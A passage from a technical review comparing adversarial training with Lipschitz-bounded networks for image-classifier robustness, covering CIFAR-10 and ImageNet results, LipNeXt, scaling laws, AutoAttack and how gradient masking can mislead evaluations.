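| Adversarial + power method | 78.8% | 43.4% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial + Toeplitz bound | 80.8% | 45.7% | 54.7% | 43.8% |

The Toeplitz penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points under the ℓ∞ attack and by 10.4 points under the ℓ2 attack at the larger budget, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The combined network's clean and ℓ2 accuracies have a reported spread of about ±2 points.

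On CIFAR-100 the pattern was the same but weaker. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 4.3 points under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.8, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, training used five PGD steps and a penalty at most an eighth as strong. The stronger of two penalties raised clean accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%, accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 from 11.8% to 12.3%, and accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 from 9.9% to 12.9%.

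### Matching the volumes of the two balls

Araujo and colleagues chose the ℓ2 budget of 0.8 because that ball has about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball used in training. In n dimensions the ℓ∞ ball has volume (2ε)ⁿ and the ℓ2 ball has volume π^(n/2) rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting them equal gives, for large n,

r ≈ 2ε √( n / (2πe) )

For 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, r is about 0.84. This is well within the range from 0.03 to 1.74, where neither ball contains the other, so the test is neither trivially easy nor trivially hard.

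An ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume overlap very little in so many dimensions. A random point in the ℓ∞ ball is almost always about 1.0 from the centre, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. A random point in the ℓ2 ball changes about 90 pixel values by more than 8/255, which puts it outside the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ2 attack therefore tests mostly different perturbations, so it is a useful check on a network trained in the ℓ∞ norm. Even with equal volumes, one attack may be harder to resist than the other, because an attacker looks for the worst point in the ball rather than a typical one.

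### Whether the two methods are complementary

Araujo and colleagues call the methods complementary, partly because of a histogram of the Jacobian's norm on CIFAR-10 test images. The regulariser made the norms more concentrated, and the change was larger with adversarial training. Araujo adds in the thesis that the median norm rose while the number of very large values fell, so the regulariser made the network steeper at a typical image and less steep at the extreme ones. Whether this improves robustness also depends on the margins, which the histogram does not show.

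The accuracy figures support a weaker claim because the experiment has no network trained with the regulariser alone, so it cannot show how much each method contributes. Farnia and colleagues did include such a network for AlexNet. Their spectral cap alone gave some robustness, adversarial training alone gave more, and the combination gave the most. The effects of the two methods probably overlap somewhat, because Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training already acts much like a penalty on the Jacobian's operator norm.

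The ℓ∞ gain is also small compared with the differences between adversarially trained networks. The network from Mądry's group kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the 42.6% that Araujo and colleagues' baseline kept under PGD. The combined network's 45.7% is less than two points above the Mądry network's result, and its clean accuracy is six points lower. The TRADES network is more accurate than the combined network both on clean images and under attack, where it leads by over seven points even though it was tested with AutoAttack.

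The ℓ2 gain is larger, as expected from a penalty on ℓ2 norms, but training on ℓ2 attacks appears to work better still. Interpolating between Rony and colleagues' results at budgets of 0.5 and 1 gives their ℓ2-trained network an accuracy of about 51% at 0.8, compared with 43.8% for the combined network. The ℓ2-trained network's clean accuracy is also eight points higher. The attacks differed, so the comparison is rough. The combined network's advantage is that it gained ℓ2 robustness without losing any ℓ∞ robustness.

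Part of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from the smaller Lipschitz constant itself. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked images starts to rise late in training while the training loss still falls. Its remedy is to attack a validation set after each epoch and stop training when the results get worse. Araujo and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 epochs and mention no early stopping. An adversarially trained baseline stopped at its best epoch might have closed some or all of the three-point gap.

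There is also evidence that robust networks don't need small layer norms. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found that three ways of shrinking the norms improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. Networks from three kinds of adversarial training had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Large layers can cancel one another out, as in C·ReLU(Cx) − C·ReLU(Cx), which is zero however large C is. Liang and Huang also proved that, if the classes are far enough apart, a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because it can be steep in places that no permitted perturbation reaches.

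These results show that small norms are unnecessary, though they could still help a particular network overfit less. The results also make it harder to attribute the gain reported by Araujo and colleagues to the Lipschitz constant without a control such as stronger weight decay.

### Combinations tested with AutoAttack

Araujo and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and PGD can overstate robustness by more than their three-point gain. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained the same architecture at 8/255 with a one-step method and measured 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks should be smaller for networks trained with many steps and tested with ten restarts, and it was about one point for the Mądry network. But a regulariser that changes the gradients could widen the gap, so it is uncertain how much of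 the gain would remain under AutoAttack.

Later work that combines the two defences also tests against AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) constrains both the Lipschitz constant and the condition number (the ratio of a matrix's largest to smallest singular value) in sparse networks trained with TRADES, and evaluates them against both attacks.

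In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) modify networks after adversarial training by setting an activation to zero if it is smaller than 1/256 of the largest value seen in that layer on the training images. They report that, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this raised the accuracy of a very large CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.70%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.00%.

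The gain of about one point remained under AutoAttack, but a smaller Lipschitz constant probably did not cause it. An activation just below the threshold becomes zero and one just above it passes through unchanged, so the function jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Chen and colleagues instead reduce an "empirical Lipschitz constant", the largest ratio of ‖Wx‖ to ‖x‖ over observed inputs x. That ratio measures how large a layer's outputs are relative to its inputs, whereas robustness depends on how much the outputs change when the inputs change. Zeroed activations also have no gradient, which could weaken the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, although Chen and colleagues ran transfer and adaptive attacks and concluded that the gain was real.

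## The strongest adversarially trained and Lipschitz-bounded CIFAR-10 models

The best CIFAR-10 networks of both kinds are now much larger than those in the direct comparisons, and both kinds train on generated images as well as real ones. The leading adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2026, reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. These two figures don't show which network is more robust, because they differ in norm, budget and whether the accuracy is measured under attack or certified, but other pairs of results allow a partial comparison.

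### Adversarial training on 300 million generated images

The 73.71% network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It is a wide residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. Its training method is close to TRADES (2019), with ten PGD steps of 2/255 per image and a weight of 5 on the second term of the loss. The main changes are the larger network and the 300 million generated images. Training took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, about nine points higher than that of the original TRADES network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is almost 21 points higher.

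RobustBench ranked this network first in April 2026, and Brau and colleagues still called it the state of the art in October. The runner-up is the same network with an add-on called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the activations. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 75.28%, which would put it first. But the add-on interferes with gradients, and an attack that replaces the add-on with a smooth approximation reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

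A newer add-on has the same difficulty. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the network's last layer with one that compares each image's features with a typical feature vector for each class. Wang reports that this raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical vectors depend partly on the predictions for the other images in the batch, so a small perturbation can change them abruptly. Wang therefore attacks two smoother substitute networks, tests the resulting adversarial images on the real one, and also runs Square Attack. This precaution is sensible, but an attack on a substitute can miss weaknesses of the real network. Other researchers need to test the 76.4% figure before it can replace 73.71% as the best result.

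*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 70-layer wide residual network with MeanSparse as the top RobustBench entry for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure may also be too high, because a stronger attack lowered the results of two MeanSparse networks on the ℓ∞ leaderboard by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

### A scaling law with a plateau near 90%

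Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven different qualities. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between the generated images and real ones, which is zero for a perfect match. Their formula for the loss under attack can be written as

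L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^η

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term approaches zero as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third falls only as the images improve. With perfect images it equals E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

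Image quality also affects how best to use more computation. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times the computation is to train a network about 3.6 times as large on a training set about 2.7 times as large. With the worst generator, the factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, because additional poor images help less.

The plateau is an extrapolation far beyond the networks that were trained. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best of those networks needed. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, though it is clearer that further scaling of the same kind would bring only small gains for a very large increase in computation.

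Some of the remaining errors may be on images that no longer fit their original labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their best network. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images, so people would also score only about 90%. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. This suggests comparing the network's 73.71% with a ceiling of about 90%, not 100%. The ceiling may depend on the network, though, since earlier research found that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily.

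### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm and easier to enlarge than earlier ones. Many earlier designs store unconstrained weights and convert them into orthogonal matrices during every training step, which is slow. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only in ways that preserve orthogonality:

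1. Compute the gradient of the loss at an orthogonal matrix X, and remove the part that would break orthogonality.
2. Turn the rest into a small update matrix A that is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
3. Replace X with X·exp(A), where exp is the matrix exponential.

The new matrix is orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

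Computing the exponential exactly would also be slow. Large networks need small training steps, however, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use Q = I + A + A²/2. Multiplying out gives

QᵀQ = I + A⁴/4

The error in one update stretches lengths by less than one part in a million. But it never shrinks them, because A⁴ has no negative eigenvalues, so the error could build up over many updates and push the Lipschitz constant above 1. Hu and colleagues therefore replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. Without this correction, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

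Brau and colleagues warn that rounding errors throughout the computation could still invalidate LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant, even if the mathematics is correct, because LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format to save time.

### Spatial shifts in place of convolutions

LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It then only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign.

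To preserve distances, the convolution's matrix must have perpendicular columns, and each column is a copy of the kernel at a different position. If the kernel has two or more non-zero weights, two copies can overlap so that only the first non-zero weight of one lines up with the last non-zero weight of the other. The dot product of the two columns is then the product of these two weights, which is not zero, so the columns are not perpendicular. The argument works only if the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel. Hu and colleagues' proof has a gap, because the two conditions it relies on also hold for the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3).

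Each LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and reverses the mixing. By default, it shifts a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation function. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the length of the gradient, as MaxMin does. It takes many blocks to combine information from distant pixels.

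Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel reduced them to 79.0% and 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that this makes the network lose information about where features were in the original image. The choice of activation made much less difference; certified accuracy was 72.7% with MaxMin.

### Certified results and robust overfitting

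The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt and BRONet, a strong earlier network with orthogonal convolutions.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
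| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar sizes and without generated images, LipNeXt improves on BRONet by 0.6 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget and 3.4 at the largest. Most of the rise from 70.6% to 81.7% therefore comes from more data and more weights rather than the new design. The design matters mainly because it makes the larger networks practical to train.

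Without generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the network further continued to raise clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training.

Part of the loss at 108/255 could instead come from a shift in the balance between clean accuracy and margin, which Chiron and colleagues' experiments showed can happen without overfitting. However, the results with generated images favour Hu and colleagues' explanation. With the same 256 million weights, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three budgets, whereas a shift in balance alone would not raise all four.

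### AutoAttack results for Lipschitz networks

Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt. For other Lipschitz networks, *LipShift* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists AutoAttack results and certified accuracies, both at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The paper's own network, LipShiFT, adapts a vision transformer by replacing attention, which combines information from different parts of an image, with shifts. CPL, SLL and LiResNet are residual networks with Lipschitz bounds.

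| Network | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| LiResNet, with generated images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| LipShiFT | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| LipShiFT, with generated images | 73.7% | 65.2% | 66.5% |

LiResNet's true robust accuracy at this budget lies between 78.1% and 82.3%, so the certified figure is at most about four points too low. If the gap is similar for the largest LipNeXt network, its accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 86%, but this is only a guess until someone runs the attack.

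LipShiFT's certified figures are less reliable than the others. To account for dropout during training, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by the share of units that dropout keeps active. But standard implementations of dropout do not change the finished network's outputs, so with such an implementation the true Lipschitz constant would be larger than the one in the certificate. Menon and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with the dropout rate, and they attribute this to the adjustment. The narrow gap between LipShiFT's last two columns may therefore reflect certificates that overstate its robustness.

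### Which figures are comparable

| Network | Clean | Robust accuracy | Evidence | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 94 layers | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Adversarially trained, 70 layers, MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.50 |
| LiResNet | 87.0% | 82.3% | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.14 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certified | ℓ2, 0.14 |
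| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certified | ℓ2, 0.42 |

The clean accuracies are directly comparable because all the networks classify the same kind of unperturbed test images. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is one point below that of the best ℓ∞-trained network and about three points below that of the best ℓ2-trained one. In the earlier comparisons, Lipschitz networks with useful certificates often lost ten points or more.

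The two AutoAttack results in the ℓ2 norm use different budgets, but they can be compared at the smaller one. Every perturbation of length 0.14 is also within a budget of 0.5, so the adversarially trained network should keep at least 87.28% accuracy at 0.14, if AutoAttack is reliable for it. That is five points more than LiResNet keeps. The adversarially trained network would stay ahead even if its accuracy were reduced by 3.1 points, the larger of the two corrections to MeanSparse on the ℓ∞ leaderboard. Adversarial training therefore has the better empirical result here, though LiResNet is no longer the strongest Lipschitz network.

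LipNeXt's 81.7% is a lower bound, so its true robust accuracy at 0.14 could be anywhere from there to 92.7%. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 95.51%, but it has no certificate to set a lower limit. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust. The 31-point difference between the adversarially trained network's 87.28% at 0.5 and LipNeXt's 55.8% at 0.42 doesn't measure robustness alone either, because the certificate is loose and the attack may have missed some adversarial examples.

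The results in the table don't show whether LipNeXt or the 73.71% network is more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 budget, and Hu and colleagues did not test LipNeXt at that budget. RobustBench includes one network with a proven result at 8/255, obtained with a different kind of certificate. This 2020 network has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proven robust accuracy. Its bounds are almost exact, but it is far less accurate than adversarially trained networks.

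### What data and model size add

Five RobustBench entries suggest how much adversarial training gains from data. All five use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width.

| Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Other additional data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
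| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from better generators | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also differ, so not all of the gain comes from the images. Still, the last entry uses half as many generated images as the one above it and is 4.6 points more robust, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that image quality matters as well as quantity. Large generated sets also limit robust overfitting. In the same paper's scaling experiments, the networks saw almost every generated image only once, so they had little chance to memorise the images.

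Larger networks also help. In one set of RobustBench entries with 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for an 18-layer residual network to 63.38% for a wide 28-layer one and 66.10% for the wide 70-layer one. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points from the smallest network to the largest. By contrast, doubling the number of weights in LipNeXt, when it was trained with generated images, added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 2.5, 0.6 and 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the three budgets. However, a single doubling is weak evidence for a general difference.

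On ImageNet, which has far more real training images than CIFAR-10, LipNeXt kept improving as it got larger, even without generated images. Going from one billion to two billion weights raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 40.3% to 41.2%. In tests on 400 of the classes with an ℓ2 budget of 1, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks.

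Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images. According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling adds about 5% certified accuracy.

Prach and Lampert suggest an explanation based on a classifier that gives each test image the label of its nearest training image. When there are already n training images, the next one has roughly a 1/n chance of being closer to the test image than all the others. Adding these chances up from n to 2n gives about ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is, so each doubling of the dataset brings the same expected number of improvements. If the improvements don't become more valuable as the dataset grows, each doubling can add at most a constant amount of accuracy. This classifier would eventually become very robust, but the number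 of images it would need seems out of reach.

The 5% rate does not hold for every network or every source of images. Going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to five million is 6.6 doublings, which at that rate would add about 33 points. Menon and colleagues gained two points of certified accuracy with five million generated images, and LipNeXt gained six with its own set of the same size. At any of these rates, further gains would require many more images, so data alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap for either approach.

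### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. For the 20 models in the ℓ2 category, the average gaps are 7.7 and 3.5 points.

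The comparison with similar architectures is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, although more than half of the matches across all categories use a related architecture rather than the same one. The ℓ∞ average also includes some unrepresentative models, such as the 2020 network with 44.73% clean accuracy and several whose defences AutoAttack broke almost completely. The ten most robust ℓ∞ models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

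By the same standard, the strongest networks now lose little clean accuracy. Bunzel's reference accuracies for ordinary wide residual networks are mostly 95.34% or 96.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is about two points below these, and the largest LipNeXt network is about three points below. The best ℓ2-trained network is 0.17 points above its reference of 95.34%.

These small gaps partly reflect the extra data. The top ten ℓ∞ models on RobustBench all use generated images, while the ordinary reference networks generally trained without them. Without generated images, the 70-layer adversarially trained network had 85.29% clean accuracy and LipNeXt had 85.0%, both at least ten points below the ordinary networks. An ordinary network trained on the same generated images would be a fairer reference for both approaches, and the gaps in clean accuracy would probably be larger.

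## How attacks, norms and certificates can mislead a comparison

A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, and may inflate it more for one defence than for the other. In Qian and Wegman's comparison on MNIST, the winning defence changed when they ran the attack for 10,000 iterations instead of 1,000. Certified accuracy is a valid lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the Lipschitz bound is correct, and one widely used program could compute bounds that were far too small.

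### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes an attack fail by giving it gradients that are zero, random or misleading, so it protects a network only until the attacker finds a way around it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes and an attack that overcomes each:

1. The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real step on the forward pass but differentiates a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass.
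2. The defence alters the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
3. The defence runs a long optimisation loop on each image, and gradients vanish or explode on their way back through it. The attacker searches over different variables, chosen so that the loop drops out of the calculation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested attacks designed to get around masked gradients on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The white-box robustness of all nine had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and reduced the accuracy of the seventh, an MNIST defence, to 55%. Some of the defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences alone.

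The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues concluded it does not mask gradients. However, they tested each defence only on its largest dataset, so they did not attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which does mask gradients. None of the nine defences limited a Lipschitz constant.

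Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
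5. A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Running an attack with a very large budget is an easy way to test it. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network's true robust accuracy can be much above 10% on a ten-class dataset. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

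Two of the MNIST results show these signs. FGSM beat PGD on Qian and Wegman's network, and Square Attack beat PGD on the Mądry network. Neither result makes the whole measurement worthless. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, which fits these networks, since gradient attacks still succeed on many of their images. A network that shows none of the five signs may still have unreliable gradients.

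### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

PGD can also fail because of a badly chosen step size. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations when the step size is fixed, so a large number of iterations does not guarantee a strong attack. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs:

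1. Start with steps of 2ε, large enough to explore the whole ball.
2. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
3. After halving it, restart from the best point found so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, run for 100 iterations at a time. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to target nine wrong classes in turn. The third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the network's scores.

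Croce and Hein tested 49 non-randomised models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for an MNIST network. They also tested nine results for randomised defences, seven of which fell by more than ten percentage points.

The table shows why they use several attacks. It gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each component attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The first three networks come from Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Atzmon et al.

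| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Atzmon | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The same search algorithm left the Pang network with 89% accuracy when it used one loss and 0% when it used the other. On the Xiao network, random search was stronger than every gradient attack. The gradient attacks gave closely matching results only on the Mądry network.

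Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, because a fixed set of attacks cannot allow for every unusual component. The attack that lowered the MeanSparse network's accuracy below AutoAttack's figure was adaptive, meaning that it was designed for that defence. Talluri cites another attack as stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This attack handles losses in which one term's gradient dominates the other's.

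Lipschitz-regularised networks can need adaptive attacks too. The tanh in Finlay and colleagues' squashing layer is an increasing function, so it cannot change which score is highest. An attacker can leave out the tanh and attack the scores that go into it, whose gradients the tanh cannot flatten. Any adversarial example found this way also fools the complete network.

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant does not move the decision boundary, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient too small for PGD to use. For example, if an image in a two-class problem has a margin of 2, and the margin falls by 4 per unit of distance in the worst direction, the decision boundary is 0.5 away. For a margin M with slope ν, the cross-entropy gradient has length ν/(1 + e^M).

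| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Slope of the margin | Distance to the boundary | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

PGD uses only the direction of the gradient, or the sign of each entry, so it can still follow a gradient of 8 × 10⁻⁸. But the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last row the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays where it started. In the first row, the Lipschitz constant is 100 times smaller, yet the decision boundary is no further away.

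Croce and Hein found that the Atzmon network's cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which explains its 79.67% in the earlier table. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to make PGD effective.

The scale of a network's class scores can bias a comparison between the two defences. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has small scores, so its cross-entropy gradient remains usable. An adversarially trained network has no such limit on its scores, so an attack that relies on cross-entropy may be weaker against it. A Lipschitz network can also have large scores if its constant is set high. Anil and colleagues set theirs to 1,000 but avoided the problem by attacking the difference between class scores.

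That difference, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, is also the basis of the Carlini–Wagner loss. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes its gradient 100 times longer without changing its direction. The loss itself still depends on scale, so an extreme factor could cause numerical trouble. The DLR loss removes the dependence altogether:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

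Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. A factor common to all the scores cancels between the numerator and the denominator. On individual ℓ∞-trained models, attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than those using DLR, and at most 5 points less. The choice of loss made little difference for the ℓ2-trained models. The scale of the scores does not affect attacks that use only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack.

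### Estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients

The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures robustness without an attack. It statistically estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points around an image, then uses that estimate to derive a distance within which there should be no adversarial example.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, and gave a counterexample. Put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

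h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

Rounding each pixel value up to one of the usual 256 levels barely affects the network's predictions. But the rounding function's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, and random samples almost never land exactly on a jump. CLEVER therefore gives the network an excellent robustness score, as if its output were constant.

The score applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a staircase with jumps isn't one. Goodfellow meets this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the ramps must be very narrow for random samples to miss them all. If the ramps cover a billionth of each step, only about three CIFAR-10 samples in a million include a pixel value on a ramp. The function is then Lipschitz, but its constant is enormous and random sampling is unlikely to detect it.

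CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They compute gradients of the scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax cannot hide them. They also sample many points around each image, so some are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradients are masked. They accept that layers without a gradient, such as one that reduces the bit depth of the image, remain a concern. The reply is reasonable for networks that mask gradients by accident, but the CLEVER score is still not a guarantee, since a finite sample can miss the steepest slope.

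### Rankings that depend on the attack

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) also sample, but during training. Their network maps each image to a short vector. For every training image x, they draw a random neighbour y and penalise the network if the two vectors are more than L‖x − y‖₂ apart, with L = 0.032. They then freeze the network and add one of three classifiers: a linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the margin), or a prototype classifier, which predicts the class whose typical example is closest. They compare all three with and without the Lipschitz penalty.

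The table lists the most robust of the six models in each test. FGSM and PGD used ℓ∞ budgets, while the Carlini–Wagner result is the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Prototype + Lipschitz | Prototype + Lipschitz | Prototype + Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype + Lipschitz | Prototype + Lipschitz | Tie: prototype with and without Lipschitz |
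| Imagenette | Prototype + Lipschitz, at larger budgets | Support vector machine + Lipschitz | Prototype + Lipschitz, by less than one standard deviation |

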